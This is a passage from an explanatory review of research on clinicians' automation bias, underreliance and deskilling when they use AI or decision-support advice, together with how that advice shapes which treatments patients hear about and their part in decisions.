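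The column without alerts separates the benefit of correct alerts from the harm of missing ones. Students caught the unsafe medicine 92% of the time with correct alerts, 51% with no alert system, and 22% when the system wrongly gave no alert. Of the gap of about 70 percentage points between correct and missing alerts, about 41 points are therefore the benefit of a correct alert and 29 are the harm from a missing one. By the formula, the alerts would have helped students catch unsafe medicines if they were right more than about 41% of the time.

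These rates should not be applied to hospitals, because the students had little prescribing experience, no real patient was at risk, and half of the cases with alerts had wrong ones. Lyell and colleagues say that the experiment cannot show how common the bias is in practice.

### Wrong advice about images

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 265 physicians in the United States and Canada (138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine) to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each case came with written diagnostic advice, which was accurate for six X-rays and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but labels attributed it to an AI system in half of the experiment and to an experienced radiologist in the other half.

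The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but the label had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians 38% better, whichever label they saw. Asking doctors whether they trust a system may therefore be a poor way to find out whether they follow it.

Gaube and colleagues also looked at individuals. Among the radiologists, 28% got both cases with inaccurate advice wrong, and 28% got both right. For the other physicians, the figures were 42% and 17%. The researchers call the doctors who got both wrong "susceptible", but susceptibility is hard to establish from two cases per doctor. Every X-ray came with advice, so nobody knows which of these doctors would have made the same mistakes without it. Some of the X-rays had abnormalities where readers often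 miss them, such as behind the heart.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestion | Correct ratings with wrong suggestion |
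|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are among the largest differences in the field, but they too come from comparing right advice with wrong advice. All 50 mammograms came with a suggestion, so the radiologists' unaided accuracy on the same images is unknown, and one can't calculate how accurate the system would have to be to help them. Sánchez adds that the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than in systems that clinics use. The table is therefore a poor guide to total errors in screening, but it shows that even very experienced readers often followed a wrong suggestion.

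In these two experiments, the advice pointed to a wrong answer. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews looked at omission errors. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. This study does include an unaided comparison, so the 32-percentage-point drop is harm caused by the AI. However, the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

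### Language models and doctors trained to question them

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026), Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who had learned about the weaknesses of LLMs would still follow bad advice from one. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

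Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wanted, read suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them saw its real suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

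The physicians who received unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those who received suggestions with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it must have scored about 62% on the others, a drop of about 23 points. Some physicians also never looked at the advice, since about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

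Because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, the trial does not measure how often ChatGPT-4o makes mistakes. It gives information about r and w in the formula, but not p. A newer model might give bad advice less often, but doctors might still follow the bad advice it gave.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result shows the effect of wrong information in general. A colleague or a textbook with the same mistakes might have misled these physicians just as badly. To tell these explanations apart, the trial would need another group that read the same altered suggestions but believed a human expert had written them. Wrong information would be enough to explain the result if that group did as badly as the ChatGPT group, but if it did better, some of the effect would come from trust in the AI.

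Gaube and colleagues used this kind of control, and their result supports the objection because inaccurate advice did similar harm under either label. But their physicians read X-rays with brief advice from an imaginary system, and few of them are likely to have had much experience with AI in 2021. The Qazi trial can't show whether doctors find a fluent answer from a chatbot they use every day more or less persuasive than the same words from a stranger.

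The objection matters more for the choice of remedy than for the size of the risk, because the patient is equally badly off whether doctors are too ready to accept advice from AI in particular or advice in general. If they are too ready to accept any advice, a course on the quirks of LLMs probably won't help much, and it would be better to get them to examine the case before they see an opinion. Gaube et al. also point out that physicians typically ask a colleague after they have reviewed the case, whereas software can present its answer first and do so for every patient.

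The trial also does not show whether the AI course helped. As Sánchez notes, all the participants had taken it, so there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. The participants still showed automation bias, but they might have done even worse without the course. Qazi's group has since run a trial of a behavioural nudge.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from an LLM that is usually right. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they tested neither explanation. If physicians did dismiss correct suggestions, teaching them to be more suspicious of LLMs would make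 this problem worse.

### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

Experience usually helps, though how much varies between tasks. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were right about twice as often as the beginners, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Experts did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. Among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a smaller effect on experts.

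Goddard's GPs with less clinical experience changed their prescriptions more often, but they did not switch from right to wrong significantly more often. The study recorded only about 27 such switches, so it could easily have missed a difference. The GPs' trust in this particular system, their confidence in their decisions and the difficulty of the case all influenced how often they switched, but their general trust in decision support did not.

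Rosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then with AI estimates at least two weeks later. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the assessments went from right to wrong. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone, while those who were more confident when working with the AI relied on it more. A pathologist's confidence after seeing the AI's estimate is therefore hard to interpret, because it may come partly from the AI.

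The evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists a time limit for half the images. Under the limit, the share of right-to-wrong switches did not rise, but the resulting errors were larger, and the final estimates were closer to the AI's. For a drug dose, the size of an error may matter more than the number of errors. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one experiment outside medicine in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Goddard had also planned to test time pressure, but too few GPs took part.

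The effect of workload is just as uncertain. Many human factors researchers had thought that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once, and the aviation experiments fitted that view. But the students in the prescribing experiment had a single task and still showed the bias. Lyell and colleagues interrupted them with a dose calculation in some cases and gave them more complicated patients in others, and neither changed the bias significantly. This is limited evidence that workload doesn't matter, because the complicated cases were barely harder than the simple ones. Students with no alerts missed 48% of the unsafe medicines in complicated cases and 46% in simple ones. The interruptions were also easier to recover from than they would be on a busy ward, because students came back to a half-completed order on the screen that reminded them where they were.

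Lyell and colleagues warn that complacency makes people less likely to notice when a highly accurate system fails. A more accurate system can still lead to fewer errors overall, even if users are more likely to follow its bad advice. Suppose a system gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases and users follow it in 60 of them. An improved version gives wrong advice in only 10 cases, but users trust it more and follow it in 8. The share of wrong advice that users follow rises from 60% to 80%, but the resulting errors fall from 60 to 8. The improvement would be much less welcome if all 8 errors affected patients with the same unusual condition.

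### Loss of unaided skill

Regular use of AI might also affect how well clinicians work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that draws a box around possible growths on the live video.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. They compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced the system and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

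The doctors may have got used to waiting for the box and searched less actively. This fits an eye-tracking study in which doctors' gaze travelled a shorter distance when they used the AI. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign examinations to AI at random, and different patients came in each period. If higher-risk patients were more likely to have AI-assisted examinations once the system was available, detection in the remaining group would have fallen without any loss of skill. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between patients, but they could not adjust for everything. Three months is also too short to show whether a decline would last.

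*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had the AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

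| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, so the doctors had neither lost skill nor clearly learned from the AI. The inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this gain almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

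Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because unaided work was measured at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the loss may come from a temporary habit that fades once doctors stop using AI. Doctors at a clinic that keeps its system would still be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the software failed.

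The two results may also be closer than they look. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI was introduced were 0.69 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the corresponding figure for larger polyps was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A modest decline would fit both results, though they are not strictly comparable, because the studies counted different growths and only the Polish figure is adjusted for differences between patients. The Norwegian evidence on beginners is even more limited, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

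Loss of skill would also complicate the accuracy formula, because unaided accuracy would no longer be a fixed baseline. In the earlier example, advice helped only if it was right more than 60% of the time. If users' unaided accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.60 and nothing else changed, that threshold would fall to 40%. The software would then appear more useful only because its users had become less accurate without it. A hospital that recorded only assisted results would not notice this decline. Sánchez proposes regular audits of clinicians' unassisted performance as a safety indicator, but researchers have not yet tested whether such audits would detect a decline in time.

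## How clinicians respond when the advice is a treatment

When software marks a growth during a colonoscopy, a laboratory can later confirm what it was. Treatment advice is harder to check, because doctors only see what happens under the treatment they give. If the man with prostate cancer has surgery and is alive ten years later but has urinary leakage, nobody can find out whether he would have lived as long under surveillance and avoided the leakage.

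Randomised trials can show that a treatment works for a group, but not whether it helped a particular patient. Suppose a trial finds that 70 of 100 patients recover with a drug and 50 of 100 recover without it. The drug works, but a doctor whose patient recovers on it cannot tell whether that patient would have recovered anyway. A doctor could therefore follow poor treatment advice for years and still see many patients get better.

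Several treatments may also be defensible for the same patient. In the 2026 sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians working without AI chose, between them, an average of 7.7 different treatments per patient, out of 14 to 16 possible ones. Treatment also takes place over time, so a doctor who gives fluids now and plans to add a vasopressor in two hours if blood pressure stays low has neither accepted nor rejected advice to start the vasopressor.

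Researchers who study treatment advice therefore need a substitute for the right answer. They can ask experts to rate the options, but the ratings will reflect how much the experts themselves value each outcome. They can invent a disease and decide how well the drug works. They can follow real patients, but they need thousands if bad outcomes are rare. Or they can measure only how much the advice changes decisions, without judging whether the changes are improvements.

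### A meaningless label and a useless drug

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) invented a disease and a drug to treat it. They recruited 120 self-described physicians through an online survey platform and analysed the results of the 105 who passed two attention checks. These 105 averaged 13 years of experience. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. The only information about each patient was a label from an AI system, which classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

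The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

A second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect. This time 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it, so the right answer was 0.

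| Experiment and measure | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| 1: effectiveness rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| 2: effectiveness rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for everyone, so withholding it did harm. The average physician withheld it from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive, and about 7 of those 13 missed a recovery that the drug would have brought. Fewer than 2 of the patients labelled highly sensitive missed a recovery for this reason. In the second experiment, the physicians gave a useless drug to most of the patients with the favourable label. With real patients, that drug might have replaced a treatment that worked.

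The physicians could have discovered both errors from the outcomes on the screen, but their treatment choices made this harder. In the first experiment, the average physician left only 3 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. About 19 of these 30 recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 labelled less sensitive, because more of them had received a drug that worked. A physician who simply compared recoveries by label would have concluded that the labels were right.

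In the second experiment the two groups recovered equally often, so that comparison would have exposed the labels. These are the approximate numbers that an average physician saw:

| Label | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 16 of 23 | 5 of 7 |
| Less sensitive | 8 of 11 | 13 of 19 |

A physician who remembered only the successes would have recalled twice as many among the patients labelled highly sensitive as among the rest. But untreated patients did just as well as treated ones, which was evidence against the drug. In both experiments, the ratings for the highly sensitive group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by the patients who took it and paid little attention to those who didn't.

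The more often physicians gave the drug to patients labelled less sensitive, the more effective they thought it was in those patients. This fits the idea that selective treatment distorts what doctors learn. Physicians could also have given the drug more often because they already believed it worked, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot prove causation.

Following the label was reasonable at first, because the disease was new to the physicians and they had nothing else to base a decision on. The instructions did not say whether anyone had tested the AI system, and Vinas and colleagues think participants probably assumed someone had. Doctors also learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. By the standard Jovchevski and colleagues propose, following the label on the first patient would not be automation bias, because no evidence against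 it was available yet.

By the sixtieth patient, physicians had plenty of evidence. In a sample of this size, chance could easily make a useless drug look 10 or 20 points effective, but rarely 50 or 60. Physicians who kept following the label out of caution could still have rated the drug low. However, testing the label properly would have meant treating some patients against its advice, which is easier to justify with fictitious patients than with real ones.

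Neither experiment included a group that saw no labels. In the second, the label can therefore explain the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings, but not why both were so far above 0. People often overestimate how well useless treatments work when many patients get better on their own, and these physicians might have done so without AI. In an earlier study of members of the public, the researchers found a similar pattern without explicitly attributing the labels to AI. The results show that a wrong classification can keep influencing judgments despite contrary evidence, but not that it matters whether the classification came from AI.

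### Choosing an antidepressant

Doctors often get equally poor feedback on real prescribing decisions. According to *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, doctors still choose antidepressants mostly by trial and error, and only about 42% to 53% of patients respond. A psychiatrist whose patient does not improve on one drug never learns how that patient would have done starting on another.

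Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested how advice affects the choice of antidepressant in a vignette experiment with 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. For each patient vignette, five experts rated 24 antidepressants as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). The clinicians chose a drug in 17 scenarios, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation attributed to a machine-learning model. The researchers had actually selected these recommendations themselves, and eight were best choices and four were poor ones. The screen also listed the model's supposed top five options, and in the scenarios with bad advice only the top one was wrong.

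| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Best choice recommended | 0.384 |
| Poor choice recommended | 0.299 |
| All 12 scenarios with advice | 0.356 |
| Always taking the top recommendation | 0.667 |

Bad advice made the clinicians' choices worse, while the small improvement with good advice could have been due to chance. With these scores, the accuracy formula from the previous section implies that advice would have to be right about 68% of the time to help. It was right 67% of the time, so the gains and losses cancelled out. For Goddard's GPs the threshold was about 48%, mainly because good advice helped them more.

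Underreliance lowered these clinicians' scores far more than overreliance did. They would have scored almost twice as high if they had always taken the top recommendation, even though a third of the recommendations were bad. But the score measures agreement with the five experts. Experienced psychiatrists scored only 0.357 unaided, which may mean that they chose badly or that the panel was too strict about what counts as a best choice.

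The written patient descriptions also included no preferences. Antidepressants differ in side effects such as weight gain and sexual problems, and a drug the panel rated as fair could be the best one for a patient who especially wanted to avoid one of these effects. The experiment tested whether clinicians' choices matched expert opinion, but it could not test whether patients would take part in the choice.

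Explanations did not protect clinicians from bad advice. Clinicians scored lowest (0.262) when a poor recommendation came with a list of details from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. Their opinions of the system also did not reliably predict their behaviour. Clinicians more familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful, but those who said they were extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity.

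### Doses and partial agreement in intensive care

Clinicians either accept or reject a recommendation for a particular antidepressant, but they can partly accept advice about a dose. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and a vasopressor for 16 patients each. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, what the AI Clinician recommended, or that recommendation with the patient data that had influenced it most.

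Doctors who saw the AI's recommendation prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw only the clinical data. The difference was 85 ml when the recommendation came with an explanation, and 70 ml when doctors saw other doctors' prescriptions instead. Only the two differences with AI advice were statistically significant. The other doctors had actually prescribed their doses, which differed from the AI's, so the results don't show that doctors trust AI more than colleagues. The figures also measure only the size of the difference, so they include any shifts away from the advice.

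Doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the advised dose was lower than usual, but more varied when it was higher, which may be because only some doctors were willing to raise the dose. Nobody knew the right dose for these patients, so Nagendran and colleagues could measure how the advice influenced doctors but not whether that influence was good for patients. They also found that doctors' ratings of the explanations were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice.

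*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a physical simulation in which doctors prescribed before they saw the AI's suggestion. After seeing it, they changed a dose in 46% of trials (105 of 228). This design shows each doctor's change directly, but a changed dose doesn't necessarily mean that the doctor accepted the recommendation.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* describes what clinicians were thinking when they agreed or disagreed with an AI's treatment advice. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while deciding whether to raise, lower or maintain fluids and vasopressors for four sepsis patients. The cases came from real records, and the clinicians saw the AI Clinician's recommendation for three of them. The researchers chose moments when the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done.

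The clinicians made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time. That looks like substantial acceptance, but clinicians who had not seen the recommendation matched it 33% of the time anyway. From the recordings, the researchers identified four patterns:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected, changed or postponed others |
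| Consider | 3 | Either followed the whole recommendation or overrode it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least some of it every time |

Clinicians changed their whole plan to match the recommendation in only 12 of the 72 decisions made with AI. In 45, the recommendation had no apparent effect on their actions. In the rest, they compromised. One clinician, for example, accepted that a vasopressor might be needed but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours.

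Clinicians often had good reasons to disagree. Eleven said they would want more information from the bedside, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The AI had no access to such tests. Others accepted the advice when they had no strong view, including one who called the choice "a coin toss". Seniority did not explain the differences, since both clinicians in the "trust" group were senior physicians.

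AI advice may also move some doctors away from their usual judgement without persuading them to follow it. Without AI, 63% of decisions matched what most of the senior physicians in the study chose unaided. With AI, 50% did, but few of the other decisions fully matched the AI's recommendation. The study was small, and the drop could be due to chance.

The researchers consider negotiation the most appropriate response when several treatments are plausible, because the clinicians who negotiated saw more than one possible treatment. But a compromise can be a treatment that neither the doctor nor the software proposed. If the software estimates that a vasopressor without fluids gives the best chance of survival, and the doctor adds fluids, that estimate no longer applies. Compromise can still work well. In the group's later trial, physicians often adapted weak recommendations into better plans.

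In these studies, clinicians weighed the AI system's advice against their own judgment without the patient's involvement. If the patient were conscious and the decision less urgent, the patient could take part too, and any compromise might then depend on what they wanted.

### Better plans with language models

Language models can help with decisions broader than which drug to give or how much. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in the preprint *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, studied what they call management reasoning, which covers treatment, further tests, patients' preferences and social circumstances. *Nature Medicine* published their trial in 2025. They gave 92 US physicians an hour to work through up to five written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources, and the other half had only those sources.

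For each case, five experts listed the reasonable answers that would earn points. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The lists were meant to be exhaustive, so nobody would be expected to give every answer, and a score of 43% is not a failing mark.

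The scoring is poorly suited to studying automation bias because physicians gained points for reasonable answers but lost none for wrong ones. A doctor who copied a long answer from GPT-4 with one dangerous suggestion in it could still have scored well. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-4 group may have done better partly by writing more. The trial shows that physicians with an LLM thought of more reasonable things to do, but not that they made fewer harmful choices.

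The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh and colleagues suggest that using the model may have been a "time out" that led the physicians to consider the patient's situation. If so, a prompt to stop and think might have helped without any AI, but the trial had no group to test this.

In an earlier trial with diagnostic cases, access to GPT-4 had barely improved physicians' scores. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that the two results could differ because of the tasks, the information available or the scoring, so they may not mean that LLMs are more helpful for treatment than for diagnosis.

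Patients' preferences matter in cases like these. Goh and colleagues give the example of a 2 cm lump in the lung, found by chance. The right next step might be an immediate biopsy for a patient unlikely to come back, or a scan for one reluctant to have an invasive procedure. They say that physicians using GPT-4 often considered such factors. But the trial reports scores for management, diagnosis, factual knowledge and case-specific reasoning, with no separate score for attention to preferences. Such a score would have shown only whether doctors mentioned preferences, because there was no patient to ask.

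A larger experiment in China found a similar benefit. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 physicians write treatment strategies for nine cases each: three without help, three with a tool that retrieved reference material, and three with an AI system that used the same material to propose several treatments and the conditions for each. Out of 100, their strategies scored 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with the reference tool and 66.3 with the AI. More than half of the benefit therefore came with access to the reference material alone.

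The biggest improvement over unaided work was in describing alternative treatments and when each would be suitable. A doctor who has written down two or three alternatives has more to discuss with a patient, but the experiment did not test whether that discussion would happen. The scores measured how fully a strategy met an expert panel's requirements, not how patients fared. Several of the researchers work for the company Medlinker, and the system builds on the medical model MedGPT, so independent testing would be valuable.

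The AI's own strategies scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it. The physicians may have relied too little on the AI, as in the antidepressant experiment, but they may also have left out points that seemed obvious to them. Scoring that rewards completeness tends to favour software that includes those points.

### A trial with real patients

The most direct evidence from ordinary practice comes from Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without an LLM assistant. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had seen the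 AI's advice on one patient might apply it to the next.

The assistant, based on GPT-4o, read what the officer entered in the patient's record and commented unprompted on the diagnosis and treatment. A green signal meant it had found no problem, yellow meant a minor problem and red meant a critical one. Officers could ignore the assistant.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the true effect could be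 a worthwhile reduction or nothing at all. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it was too small to show whether the assistant had a modest benefit.

Officers with the assistant wrote better notes. Among 2,000 consultations that experts reviewed, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the assistant as without it. However, officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. The trial found no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly with and without the assistant.

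Experts also reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert. They judged 92% of the advice to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They therefore did not fully follow at least 720 pieces of good advice. The experts considered the officers' decision whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases.

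This suggests that underreliance was the larger problem, at least for red alerts. The figures are not an acceptance rate for the assistant as a whole, because a red alert appeared only when its advice differed seriously from what the officer had entered. Agreement was presumably higher in green and yellow cases. Partial adherence is also hard to interpret, since an officer might follow the most important part of the advice and leave out something minor, or do the opposite.

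Agweyu and colleagues point out that newer models may do better than GPT-4o. A better model would help patients only if clinicians used more of its good advice, and clinicians in this trial left a lot of good advice unused.

In the trial, 826 patients answered questions about their visit, including how well the officer communicated and how clearly they explained things. Satisfaction was the same in both groups, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the assistant. Patients never saw the software's screen. These results are reassuring about courtesy and clarity, but they don't show whether officers discussed alternatives, because a patient can be satisfied with a clear explanation of the only treatment mentioned.

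Some doctors see the patient's role as central when they use AI tools. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 kidney-transplant physicians in Germany who had tried a tool that predicts rejection and loss of the transplant. Most stressed the importance of meeting the patient directly, and one described their role as counselling patients, who have the final say. The tool did not recommend treatments, however, and the physicians were describing what they believed they should do. The researchers did not observe whether patients actually had the final say.

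## How a recommendation on the clinician's screen reaches the patient

Patients don't usually see the software that advises their doctors. In the prostate example, the 66-year-old man learns about the recommendation only from his urologist. The urologist reads the ranking, decides which treatments to mention, describes them and recommends one, and the man accepts or objects. His part in the decision can shrink at each step, even if the ranking is medically sound.

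Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time. Much of what they know about doctors' influence on patients comes from studies of care without AI. Those studies also show how much patients participate without AI, and so how much participation could be lost.

### Participation without AI

In *Informed Decision Making in Outpatient Practice* (1999), Braddock, Edwards and colleagues reported on audio recordings of 1,057 visits to 124 US primary care physicians and surgeons, which contained 3,552 decisions. The researchers set a different standard for each level of complexity. For a basic decision, such as a routine blood test, the physician only had to explain what the decision was about and either invite the patient to take part or ask for a preference. For a complex decision, such as surgery, the discussion had to cover all seven elements in the table.

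| Element | All decisions | Complex decisions |
|---|---|---|
| What the decision is about | 71% | 83.9% |
| The patient's preference | 21% | 27.2% |
| Alternatives | 11.3% | 29.5% |
| Benefits and risks of the alternatives | 7.8% | 26.3% |
| The patient's role in deciding | 5.9% | 18.4% |
| Uncertainties | 4.1% | 16.6% |
| Whether the patient has understood | 1.5% | 6.9% |

Only 9.0% of the decisions met the standard. The rate was 17.2% for basic decisions, zero for the 1,478 intermediate decisions (many of them about medication), and only one in 217 for complex decisions.

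Seven elements is a demanding standard, but the scoring was lenient. Even a brief mention of an element counted, and "Does that sound reasonable?" counted as asking for a preference. When the researchers applied the basic standard to every decision, 20.4% met it. Half the physicians had faced at least two malpractice claims, so the sample was not typical. The recordings also date from 1993.

Later studies often use OPTION, a scale on which observers score how much a clinician involves the patient. The original version has 12 items, such as drawing attention to a decision that needs to be made or asking how involved the patient wants to be. Observers give each item 0 to 4 points and convert the total to a score out of 100, so a clinician who made only a minimal attempt at every item would score 25. According to *Shared Decision‐Making and Body Mass Index in Australian Antenatal Care*, observers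 score the decision in which the clinician involved the patient most, so the result is more likely to overstate patient involvement than understate it.

Scores are still low. The mean was 14.3 in *Clinicians’ Involvement of Patients in Decision Making*, where no clinician asked how involved the patient wanted to be. It was 34.6 in the 78 consultations analysed in *Shared decision making in pharmacotherapy decisions, perceived by patients with bipolar disorder*. The 2024 study *Visual decision aids to support communication and shared decision-making* used a five-item version of the scale and found a mean of 46 in 35 recorded consultations. The versions and specialties differ, so the higher mean doesn't show that practice has improved. Ordinary consultations may well score lower, because the 2024 study set out to examine how clinicians used visual decision aids.

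Lack of time may be part of the explanation, but the evidence is mixed. The primary care visits that Braddock and colleagues analysed lasted 16.5 minutes on average and typically covered three concerns, which leaves about five and a half minutes for each, yet discussions were not significantly more complete in longer visits. In the bipolar study, consultation length was the only factor tested that was significantly related to the OPTION score. *Perceptions and observations of shared decision making during pediatric otolaryngology surgical consultations* reports the same pattern, though scores stayed low even in the longer consultations. Involving a patient also takes time, so it could be the reason some consultations were longer.

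### Which treatments the patient hears about

The experiments in the previous section show that advice on a screen can change which treatment a clinician prefers. A change in which treatments the clinician mentions might be more serious for the patient. If a urologist reads a recommendation for surgery and never mentions surveillance, the patient can't choose surveillance or object to its omission unless he has heard of it elsewhere.

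Doctors often leave out alternatives even without software. In the 1993 recordings, about 70% of complex decisions involved no discussion of them. In those consultations, a single recommendation on the screen would have displaced little discussion, while a set of options might have prompted some. The risk from a single recommendation is greatest with doctors who would otherwise have discussed the alternatives. It is not known how often a ranking changes what these doctors mention, because the vignette experiments recorded what clinicians chose, not what they would have told a patient.

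*The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* describes how doctors' language has changed since the 1960s, when they mostly announced the treatment ("Take this to the chemist"). Doctors today more often list options, make suggestions or ask what the patient thinks. But a list can still constrain the patient if the doctor signals a favourite, rules something out or argues for one option. Suppose the urologist says, "There's surgery, there's radiotherapy, or we could just watch it, though most men want it dealt with." He has mentioned all three options, but "just watch it" and the remark about most men steer the patient away from surveillance.

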